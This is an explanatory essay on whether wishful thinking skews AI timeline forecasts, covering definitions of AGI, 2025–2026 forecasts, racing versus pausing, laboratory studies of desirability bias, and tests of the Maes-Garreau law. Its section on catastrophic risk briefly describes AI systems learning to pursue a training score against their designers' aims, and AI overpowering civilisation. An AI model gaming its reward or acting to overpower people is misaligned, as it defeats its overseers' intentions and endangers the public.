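# Motivated reasoning in forecasts of AI timelines and the risks of racing

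## AI timelines, catastrophic risk and the dispute over speed

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world, ideally with a probability for each date. Company heads, researchers, investors and officials use timelines to decide how much to spend, how urgently to regulate, and whether to speed up or slow down. Many forecasters have a stake in the answer. Some own part of an AI company or have built a career on a particular view of the field. Others hope that advanced AI will lengthen their lives or fear that it will kill them. Motivated reasoning is searching for, weighing or interpreting evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. If it affects AI timelines, it may also affect how fast people build AI and how much danger they accept in doing so.

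### What the forecasts are about

Most timelines concern one of two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive work. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, which would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Either could arrive without the other. A system that automated only scientific research might transform an economy without being AGI, while an AGI too expensive to use would have little effect on society.

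Neither term has a settled meaning. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human authors checked it. One definition, from OpenAI's founding charter, is systems that can do most economically valuable work. A group led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks compares machines with a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains, and on that scale it gave GPT-4 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. Another definition is AI that can automate AI research, since a machine that improves its own successors might set off a rapid series of further gains.

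Even forecasters who agree on which ability they are forecasting may be predicting dates for different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it visibly changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. The gaps between these events vary widely. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

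The wording of a question also affects forecasts a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". Some of that 69-year gap may reflect the time it takes to deploy the machines, but framing a single definition differently also moved answers by ten to fifteen years.

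A forecast with no definition is harder still to use. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review that makes predictions and grades them a year later. Its last prediction reads "AGI 2027". In the Korean essay *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), Lee (2026) objects that Benaich gave no definition for it. The objection seems right, because whoever grades the prediction in 2027 will have to choose the test after seeing the result, which makes it easy to choose one that gives the answer they hoped for.

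### One date or many

A timeline given as a single year is usually a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Two forecasters can both name 2040 even if one thinks the event almost impossible before 2035 and the other gives it a 15 percent chance by 2029. A government that hears only "2040" cannot tell the two forecasts apart, although the second implies that it should prepare at once.

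The most careful recent survey gives a range of dates as well as a median. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's middle date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by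 2065.

The 2050 figure is a conditional median, so it leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the conditional forecasts by the 80 percent chance that it does agree gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 percent only after 2050. These estimates are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers. The superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a conditional median of 2047.

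In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first paper on the same panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even someone who knew which expert to trust would therefore still have a wide range of dates.

### How far apart the forecasts lie

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end of the range, and its forecasts changed a lot within a year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines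 only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" was likely to arrive in 2027. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

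The main cause of the November shift was a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was advancing at about twice its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model.

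That is a large conclusion to draw from one report. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and that OpenAI, using a similar metric and publishing richer data, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Others took METR's finding seriously but did not go as far as the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below one half.

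Company leaders also give early dates. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, reported in October that the head of Google DeepMind had lowered his earlier estimate of three to five years. The headline does not define AGI. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, falls in between.

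| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job, at up to five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Metaculus, early 2026, as Sarma and colleagues report it | The site's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions of AGI | Median about 2033 |
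| Amodei, January 2026, as Sarma and colleagues report it | Nobel-laureate performance in several fields | One to two years |
| Hassabis, October 2026, as Hunt reports it | "AGI" | Two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |

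Some of this spread would vanish if everyone used the same definitions. A superhuman AI researcher needs to excel at only one occupation, inside one company, at whatever cost the company will bear, whereas the institute's AGI must be on sale and affordable. The panel also answered six months before METR's report appeared. But AI that beats top experts at virtually every task is close to what the panel had in mind, and differences in price and availability can hardly account for the gap between 2027 and 2050. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the field, people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still hold very different views.

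### How forecasters arrive at a date

Every available method of forecasting AGI has a weakness. Surveys draw on people who know the technology, but none of them has a record of predicting AGI, because it has not yet happened. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus react faster and do well on short-range questions, but they must define "AGI" in terms a referee can check. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the sites' forecast dates earlier, since a narrower definition is easier to meet. The Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

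Other forecasters build models. The best known, published by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020, estimates how much computation a human brain performs, projects when developers will be able to afford a comparable amount for training an AI, and uses that date as a guide to when AGI will arrive. It gave a median around 2050, and versions with newer data give dates near 2030. But estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and the forecast relies on an assumption that equal computation leads to equal intelligence. A simpler method is to extend a trend. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a human professional. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Forecasters can extend the trend to tasks that take a week or a month, but this method can't predict a plateau or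 a breakthrough.

Some people treat investment as a forecast, reasoning that companies would not spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres unless they expected a great deal from AI. Sarma and colleagues are wary of this because the firms that spend most also make some of the boldest predictions, and a firm may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind.

They draw some confidence from the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, forecasting sites and computational models. These sources are not fully independent, though, because everybody is impressed by the same new AI models and forecasters read one another. The field mostly lacks settled bets. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found most of them too slow, but this tested short-range predictions rather than AGI dates.

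### Why advanced AI might cause a catastrophe

The date when such systems arrive matters partly because they could cause a catastrophe. In this debate, a catastrophe is an outcome of AI development that kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. There are two main accounts of how one might happen.

In the first, people use AI to do the damage. A terrorist group or a would-be dictator could use AI that is good at cyberattacks, biological research or persuasion. Sarma and colleagues note that such abilities may appear before AGI, however AGI is defined.

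The second account concerns what the systems themselves do. Developers train a modern AI by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by specifying its aims directly, and a system can learn to pursue the score at the expense of what its designers wanted. Mother Jones cites a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a prominent example of this tendency. The fault is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could become dangerous if AI takes over AI research and each generation builds the next faster than anyone can check what it has learned to pursue. Cotra, who now works at METR, expects that the resulting systems could rapidly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

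Each step is open to dispute. Recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue, simulated tests can overstate a system's abilities, and skill at AI research might not be enough to produce a runaway acceleration. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones describes an overthrow that soon as an outlier view, even among people who worry about AI takeover.

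Forecasters cannot calculate the risk of an AGI catastrophe from past cases. An insurer can price fire cover because many houses burn every year and many more do not, but nobody has built AGI, so there is no record of how often it leads to catastrophe. Accidents with weaker systems show how things can go wrong, but not how often they would with much stronger ones. The statistics may never accumulate, since a bad enough first catastrophe would leave no survivors. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their judgement of arguments, and debate does not reliably bring them to agreement. In one tournament that Sarma and colleagues discuss, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate.

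### Racing, pacing and pausing

Three strategies dominate the dispute over speed. One is racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible because a rival might do so first. A company that hurries only to deliver medical cures sooner is not racing in this sense, though a company can have both motives.

Pacing means holding the advance of AI capabilities to a rate that safety work can match, which requires an agreed way to measure that advance. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*, his newsletter of early December 2026, that OpenAI has suggested using the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves. By then, Amodei had published a second essay in favour of pacing, which proposed what legislation should contain.

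In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues called for pausing or substantially slowing the development of more capable AI, ideally with a halt across the industry and then an international agreement.

Slowing or pausing AI development would change the timelines. The AI Futures Project assumes in its timelines that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its 2027 date is a forecast of technical progress if nobody chooses to slow down.

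The dispute rests on two questions, whether people's wishes distort their forecasts and whether competition between developers raises the risk of catastrophe. The answer to one could be yes and the other no. Rivals with accurate beliefs might still cut safety work because each fears losing, and a developer with no rivals might still cause a disaster by convincing itself that the danger isn't serious.

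The head of an AI company who decides whether to race needs to know how close the rivals are, how likely a hurried system is to do terrible harm, and what people would lose by waiting. The only guide to all three is a forecast, very often the decision-maker's own. An executive who wants to win has a motive to conclude that the danger is small, as a campaigner who has warned of disaster for years has to conclude that it is large. The campaigner could then press for a delay in which people die who would have been saved by earlier cures. Investors have their own reasons to believe in an early date. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs a fund that bets on AI, told its investors in November to expect human-level AI around 2027–2028, according to Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate*.

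A forecaster's motive does not prove that the forecast is biased or wrong. But using a formal model does not rule out bias. In August, Lifland and colleagues conceded that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their model's inputs. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing, except that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version before he settled on his own figures.

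## What wishful thinking is and when it bends predictions

Lifland and colleagues could not rule out that their own wishes had affected the figures they chose, and an outsider knows even less about what influenced a forecaster. In an invented example, Nora is a researcher at an AI company who owns shares in it and has an illness that she hopes advanced AI will cure. When a survey asks her for the chance of AGI by 2035, she answers 40 percent. Suppose an impartial person who knew everything she knows would have answered 30 percent, although nobody could establish that about a real forecaster. Her hopes may have added the extra ten percentage points, but several other things could also explain them.

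### Wanting a conclusion and wanting an outcome

Much of the modern work on motivated reasoning goes back to a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She collected experiments in which people who wanted to reach a particular conclusion were more likely to reach it, whether they were judging their own character, a medical test or the strength of an argument. She argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification for it that seems reasonable given the evidence they have.

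One of her own experiments, described in Krizan and Windschitl's *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, shows how easily people can do this. She told participants that half of American marriages end in divorce, then gave them six traits of a fictitious person. Participants thought the traits they shared with this person protected a marriage, although some had read one list of traits and others its exact opposite. On average, they put their own chance of divorce at 20 percent.

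Wishful thinking is narrower than motivated reasoning because it concerns only expectations about what will happen. It means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one fears it. Krizan and Windschitl class it as a kind of motivated reasoning but doubt that it is as strong as the other kinds, because events usually show whether a forecast was right. Someone may never discover that she thinks too well of her own character, but if she expects to win a bet and loses, she is both wrong and disappointed, which gives her a reason to restrain her optimism.

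A wish could affect Nora's forecast at three points. She might look mainly for evidence of rapid progress. She might skim an encouraging paper but check a sceptical one line by line, and demand stronger evidence before believing the sceptical one. Ditto and Lopez found something similar in 1992 when they tested people for an enzyme deficiency that did not exist. Participants who thought the deficiency was harmful took longer to accept the result, repeated the test more often and rated it as less accurate than participants who thought it was harmless. Or Nora might search for evidence and weigh it fairly, then raise her final answer slightly.

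### Other explanations for the same forecast

If wishful thinking raised Nora's estimate, a change in what she wants would lower it again, even with the same evidence. Without her shares and her illness, she would have said 30 percent. The other explanations have different implications.

People can be overoptimistic without having a motive. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, point out that people may underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them what causes it. Nora may likewise have extended a trend too far or misunderstood a benchmark. If so, a colleague who used the same method but had no stake in the answer would make the same mistake, and Nora would make it just as often on questions whose answers she doesn't care about.

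The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, such as finishing a tax return. It would make Nora underestimate how long her own team will take to build its model, but would give her no particular reason to underestimate how long a rival will take.

A selection effect skews the forecasts of the company's staff as a group. If the company attracts people who already expect AGI soon, its employees will give early dates even if none of them changed their minds after joining. In that case, a forecast Nora made as a student would be as early as her forecast today. Her belief may even have created her stake, if she bought the shares because she expected AGI. The same doubt applies to any correlation between hopes and expectations. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 percent of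 Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Those figures could result from wishful thinking, but also from voters moving towards the likely winner or knowing more about their own candidate than about the other one.

A strategic statement is a forecast made to influence investors, rivals or governments. For example, Nora might believe the probability is 30 percent but say 40 because shareholders are listening. Her private notes, or the odds she would accept in a bet, would then show 30.

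Defensive pessimism has the opposite effect. People sometimes underestimate the chance of an outcome they want so that they will suffer less if it doesn't happen. In one study that Krizan and Windschitl discuss, students who were short of money thought they were more likely to receive an extra university bill than students who could afford one did. This pessimism tends to grow as the news approaches. It might lead Nora to say 20 percent, and less as 2035 came closer. Since hope and defensive pessimism can affect the same person at once, an answer of 30 percent would not prove that neither had influenced her.

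All of this assumes that Nora cannot do much about the outcome. A runner who wants to win trains harder, so her wish is a good reason to expect a win, and Krizan and Windschitl leave such cases out of their definition. One researcher among thousands has little influence on when AGI arrives. The head of a large AI company has much more, and an ambition to build AGI by 2030, backed by many billions of dollars, makes AGI by 2030 more likely. Because an executive's forecast is partly a plan, it is difficult to show that the forecast is wishful thinking.

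### Why someone might be better off with a false belief

*Optimal Expectations* (2005), by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, offers a reason why wishful thinking might benefit people, though most psychologists treat it as an error. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so a hopeful belief gives pleasure now, but it also causes mistakes later because people act on it. In the paper's model, a person holds the beliefs that best balance the pleasure against the mistakes.

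A toy case with invented numbers shows how this works. Let p be the honest probability of the event and q the probability that Nora believes. Each unit of belief gives her pleasure a, and the cost of her mistakes grows with the square of the distance between q and p. The value to her of believing q is then

aq − c(q − p)²

where c measures how much a wrong belief hurts her. The best q is the one at which a little more belief would bring as much extra cost as extra pleasure. The extra pleasure is always a and the extra cost is 2c(q − p), so the two are equal when

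q = p + a/(2c)

With p = 0.3, a = 0.1 and c = 0.5, this gives q = 0.4, which is Nora's 40 percent. Compared with believing the honest 30 percent, she gains 0.01 in pleasure and loses 0.005 through mistakes.

A small departure from the honest forecast carries almost no penalty. Moving from 0.30 to 0.31 adds 0.001 in pleasure and a penalty of only 0.00005. Anyone with feelings about the outcome therefore ends up at least slightly biased in this model, and the size of the bias depends on c. If Nora were about to stake her savings on the forecast, c might be 5 and she would believe 0.31. If nothing in her life depended on it, c might be 0.1 and she would believe 0.8. The penalty includes only consequences that she bears herself. A government that relied on her forecast could do great damage, but that prospect would not restrain her unless she minded it. The formula also covers dread. If a were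 −0.1 and c were 0.5 again, she would believe 0.2.

It is hard to see how Nora can enjoy believing 0.4 if she knows that the honest figure is 0.3, or how she strikes the balance if she doesn't know it. Krizan and Windschitl raise this puzzle about any theory in which people adjust their optimism to suit their purposes, and admit that current methods do not easily resolve it. The usual reply is that people don't do the calculation but behave as if they had. That version of the model can still be tested, because if it is right, people who stand to lose more from a wrong belief should be less biased, and the bias should appear in their probabilities as well as their predictions.

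### Experiments that assign the wish

To show that a wish causes a forecast, an experimenter has to assign wishes at random. The usual method is to tell participants how many cards in a pack are marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them something, then ask whether the next card will be marked. The payoff doesn't affect the draw, so it shouldn't affect the prediction. Marks tried this with children in 1951, using packs in which one card in ten was a picture card. Almost half of the children expected to draw a picture card when it would gain them a point, and none did when it would lose them one. The difference was smaller in adults. In Irwin's 1953 version, 61 percent of undergraduates expected a marked card when it won points and 48 percent when it lost them.

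In 2007, Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments on wishful thinking, though a thorough search had found only 30. In games of chance, across 12 samples and 841 people, the odds that adults would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it. At that ratio, if half of a group predicted a card when they did not want it, about 69 percent would predict it when they did.

The effect vanished when the experimenters asked for probabilities or ratings of confidence. Across nine samples and 286 people, the average difference between wanted and unwanted outcomes was 0.01 standard deviations, practically zero. This counts against the optimal-expectations model, at least for card games, where everybody has just heard the true odds. The evidence on the model's other prediction is thin, since few studies rewarded people for accuracy or told them to be accurate. Doing so reduced the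 odds ratio for yes-or-no predictions only from 2.31 to 2.09, a difference that could easily be chance.

Predicting contests and other events that do not depend on chance alone is closer to AI forecasting. For these events, experimenters had asked only for probabilities, and wishes raised them by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect, across five samples and 409 people. Results varied a great deal. Holding a lottery ticket that depended on the Dow Jones index did not change people's estimates of how the index would move. In a study by Klein, participants stood to win $15 if a particular person won a contest at estimating numbers of dots. Their hopes raised their estimates of that person's chances only if they had first heard that a contestant had won an opening round. As one would expect from Kunda's account, they needed some evidence to support their hopes, even if it was as weak as the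 result of one round.

Wanting an outcome can also make people too pessimistic about it. Krizan and Windschitl put students into pairs and promised them more money if their teammate won a trivia contest. The students were too optimistic about their teammate's chances on easy subjects such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music. They seem to have thought mostly about their teammate and forgotten that the opponent faced the same questions. A forecaster who longs for AGI might similarly dwell on the obstacles to it.

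### Guesses and probabilities

A wish can change people's predictions without changing the probabilities they give. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, proposed that people often weigh the evidence fairly, but guess what they would like when the evidence leaves them having to guess. A pack with five marked and five unmarked cards forces a guess. Even with four marked cards in ten, a person who wants a marked card can know that the odds are against it and still predict one on this draw. Trivia questions are different, because someone who thinks that a blue whale is probably louder than a lion would contradict herself if she answered "lion", however much money that answer would bring her.

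The team tested this "biased guessing" account in five small experiments with students. Participants could gain or lose $1 if a particular answer turned out to be correct, whatever they had predicted. In the first four experiments, they also earned 25 cents for each accurate prediction. A computer announced what each card was worth so that the experimenter could not give hints.

| Task | Participants | Favoured the answer when it would win $1 | Favoured it when it would lose $1 |
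|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, experiment 1 | 15 | 68.7% | 38.0% |
| Cards, experiment 2 | 15 | 66.7% | 40.7% |
| Ordinary trivia, experiment 2 | 39 | 57.9% | 52.3% |
| Near-impossible trivia, experiment 3 | 30 | 48.3% | 30.8% |
| Cards, choice of two answers, experiment 4 | 22 | 72.3% | 37.7% |
| Cards, sliding scale of likelihood, experiment 4 | 24 | 54.2% | 46.3% |

The differences for ordinary trivia and for the sliding scale were too small to distinguish from chance. Near-impossible questions, such as whether Paris established its first police force in 1676 or 1667, produced a clear bias. But ordinary questions in the same experiment showed a weaker tendency in the same direction, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

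In the fifth experiment, 44 students gave both a statistical assessment and a hunch about every draw. For packs with five cards of each kind, their assessments averaged a realistic 50 percent whether the card in question would win or lose them money. Their hunches, given on a separate scale, were more hopeful, averaging 61 for a winning card and 52.5 for a losing one.

The gap between predictions and likelihood judgments also appears when both questions offer the same two answers. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues showed 269 students at the University of Iowa a close college basketball game. A coin toss decided which team was "theirs", and they would get a chocolate bar or other candy if it won. The video stopped ten seconds before the end, with the red team one point ahead and the white team in possession.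 Some students had to say which team would win, and 75.4 percent of them picked their own. The others had to say which team was more likely to win, and 48.9 percent picked their own. Since both groups chose between the same two teams, the gap can't be explained by one group having a sliding scale that allows for shades of opinion.

Almost all of the difference came from supporters of the white team, which most viewers thought was in the weaker position. When asked who would win, 74.1 percent of them said white, but only 31.1 percent did when asked who was likelier to win. Park and colleagues think people hear a request for a prediction as an invitation to give a hunch. In a separate study, 101 people rated both requests on a five-point scale from assessment to hunch, and they placed the request for a prediction only slightly closer to a hunch, at 3.34 compared with 2.88 for the request for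 a likelihood.

Experts can also make predictions that are more optimistic than their own probability estimates. Park and colleagues cite work by Milkov on petroleum specialists, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed after giving it a chance of less than 30 percent. No experimenter had assigned the specialists an outcome to hope for, so the example does not show that hope caused their predictions.

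How clearly the evidence favors one outcome also matters. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues had 53 students examine pairs of toy cars and predict which would win a race down a sloping board. Each student belonged to the blue or the yellow team and could earn a snack if that team won often enough. When the two cars looked equally fast, students predicted a yellow win 74.55 percent of the time if they were on the yellow team and 43 percent if they were not. When the yellow car looked clearly faster, there was no real difference between the two groups (85.27 and 82.50 percent).

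The races also gave evidence against the biased-guessing account. If people favor the outcome they want whenever a prediction feels like a guess, random bumps on the track should have increased the bias. They did not in the first experiment. A second experiment, with 72 students, used an even more chaotic track, on which the slower-looking car won about a third of the uneven races, but this made no difference either. Across six studies and two kinds of task, the team found some sign of the expected effect in one of the tasks but no overall support for it. Wishes seem to bias predictions more when the evidence is evenly balanced than when the outcome is simply random.

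For Nora, these results mean that the wording of the question matters. If a journalist asks whether AGI will arrive by 2035, she may say yes while privately thinking it less likely than not. Her survey answer is harder to attribute to hope because it is a probability, and most of these experiments did not find a ten-point shift in probabilities.

### Fear and ambiguous evidence

A participant who has just heard that four cards in ten are marked has little room to misread the evidence. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, reports five experiments with 1,714 participants in which the evidence was easier to misread. Participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which meant that an electric shock or a loss of money might follow. They misread the threatening patterns more often than the harmless ones, especially when the pattern was ambiguous.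 The experiments found no such effect for patterns that promised a gain.

This is better evidence for the optimal-expectations model than the card games are. People waiting for a possible shock have a strong motive to believe that it won't come, and here the motive affected how they perceived the evidence. But the toy formula treats hope and fear the same way, so it predicts an effect for gains too, and none appeared. In the card experiments, by contrast, a prize changed people's guesses at least as much as a penalty did. One conjecture that would reconcile these results is that people lean towards a pleasant answer when they have to guess, while dread affects how they perceive the evidence in the first place.

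If fear affects AI forecasters as it affected these participants, those who dread AGI will tend to think it further off, and a catastrophe less likely, than the evidence suggests. But critics usually accuse people who warn of disaster of exaggerating, and wishful thinking about the disaster itself can't explain exaggeration. Critics would have to point to another motive, such as a wish to be proved right after years of warnings or a habit of bracing for the worst, and the shock experiments provide no evidence for either. The experiments apply more readily to a developer who sees ambiguous signs of danger in the company's own system and concludes that nothing is wrong.

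### From the laboratory to AI timelines

AI forecasting has several of the conditions that favour wishful thinking in the laboratory. The evidence is ambiguous enough for well-informed people to reach very different dates, so many forecasters are closer to the student with two similar toy cars than to the one with an obvious winner. Feedback is also slow, since someone who predicts AGI in 2050 may never have to answer for it, whereas a card player learns the result within the hour. Gilovich and colleagues found that people grew less overconfident about a task as the time to perform it approached. If forecasts behave in the same way, predictions about AGI in 2050 should be more biased than predictions about next year's benchmark scores.

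Forecasts also take different forms. Nathan Benaich's "AGI 2027" is a prediction with no probability attached, the kind of answer that wishes affected most in the Iowa experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for probabilities, which should reduce the bias somewhat. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the card, trivia, basketball and toy-car experiments all asked what would happen, not when. Finding out whether people predict AGI earlier so that it falls within their own lifetimes requires data on actual AI forecasts.

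The participants are the most obvious reason for caution. Most of those in Iowa were students who spent a short session, for a dollar or a snack, on a task they had no reason to think about again. Nora's stakes are far larger, but larger stakes do not necessarily mean more bias. If her pleasure in the belief and the penalty for her mistakes both grew tenfold, a/(2c) would stay the same and she would still believe 0.4. Her bias would grow only if the pleasure grew faster than the penalty. A forecaster whose reputation depends on accuracy has more to lose from a mistake than a student does, while one who earns attention now for a forecast that nobody can check for decades may have less.

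Another difference is that the experiments measured the effect of a wish within minutes, while Nora has had years to choose her employer, her friends and her reading. Krizan and Windschitl deliberately left such slow influences out of their list of ways a wish might affect a forecast. Her bias may have grown over those years, or critics may have argued her out of it.

A person's general optimism is also little help in predicting wishful thinking. In 2010, Windschitl and colleagues gave their card and trivia players a standard optimism test, and the scores barely predicted who would lean towards the answers that paid. The correlations were 0.14 for card predictions, 0.12 for trivia and −0.06 for hunches.

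## Do people date AI to suit their own lifetimes?

Wishful thinking would shorten the timeline of a patient who hopes AI will cure her illness, but lengthen that of a translator who is afraid of losing his job to AI. Critics who call a forecast wishful therefore need to name the wish to show which way the forecast is wrong, and AI forecasters may have several wishes.

| What the forecaster wants | Effect on the timeline if the wish biases it |
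|---|---|
| To see AGI, or have it cure ageing | A date before the forecaster's own death |
| To be doing important work | A date near enough for the work to matter |
| To keep a job that AGI could do | A later date |
| To avoid a catastrophe that AGI might cause | A later date, or none at all |

Some well-known people hope that AI will cure ageing. *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* names the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Robert Freitas among the writers who have explored the idea that AI will greatly lengthen human life. But someone who hopes for a cure may also think that AGI could kill everyone, which gives her one motive to expect it soon and another to expect it late. If half of a group longed for AGI and the other half dreaded it, their biases could cancel out, making the group's average forecast look unbiased.

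To detect wishful thinking, a researcher needs to look for a wish that would leave a recognisable pattern in the predicted dates. The wish to survive is a good candidate because it would make the predicted date depend on the forecaster's age.

### The Maes-Garreau law

In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected people to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She gave a talk about this in 1993. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, she had looked at everyone she could find who had publicly predicted such copying, and in every case the predicted date matched the year that person would turn 70. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check the result.

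Kevin Kelly, an editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, turned Maes's observation into a law in 2007. He named it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed that people also predicted that other technologies would arrive within their own lifetimes. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly defined the point as the latest date a prediction could come true while the person who made it was still alive, about a year before that person's expected death. The law reads, "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

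The weak version of this claim is that people expect AGI before they die. The strong version is that they expect it just before they die, as in the cases that Maes collected. The weak version is hard to use as a test of wishful thinking, because a 30-year-old who honestly thinks AGI is 20 years away also fits it. The strong version implies a much more unusual pattern. If everyone expects to live to 80, a 30-year-old should put AGI about 50 years away and a 60-year-old about 20, even though both have seen the same evidence.

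The strong reading is somewhat plausible psychologically. If Kunda is right that people need a justification for the conclusion they want, a forecaster who finds an early date hard to justify could settle for the latest date at which AI could still save her.

Kelly's own evidence was thin. He collected all the predictions he could find of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI would change the world beyond anything people can now imagine. Half gave a date within the predictor's lifetime, assuming the predictor lived to 100. That falls short of "most", and assuming a more ordinary lifespan could only have lowered the share. Kelly also suggested that people tend to date future technologies too early because they find it hard to picture the world after their own death. So even if the dates clearly clustered just before the predictors' deaths, wishful thinking might not be the cause.

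### Testing the law on 95 predictions

The best-known test came five years later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, had commissioned a search for predictions about AI published since 1950. The search found 257, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human cognitive abilities. In *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of these to a single year. Armstrong used the midpoint of a range and the median answer from a group of experts. If someone had predicted only a partial or a superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

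They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, taking 80 as the normal lifespan, and compared the year of expected death with the year predicted for AI. Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22 percent) fell within five years before or after the expected death. An earlier version of the analysis, in the blog post *AI timeline predictions*, found 6 out of 37 (16 percent).

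If the predicted dates were spread evenly from 30 years before the predictor's death to 30 years after it, one in six, or about nine of the 55, would fall in that ten-year window by chance. The actual count of twelve is slightly higher, but well within the range of chance. Sotala's count didn't support the weak reading either, since 31 predictions placed AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 did not. That count is slightly biased against the law, because it included some predictors of unknown age whose dates were so distant that they would obviously be dead by then.

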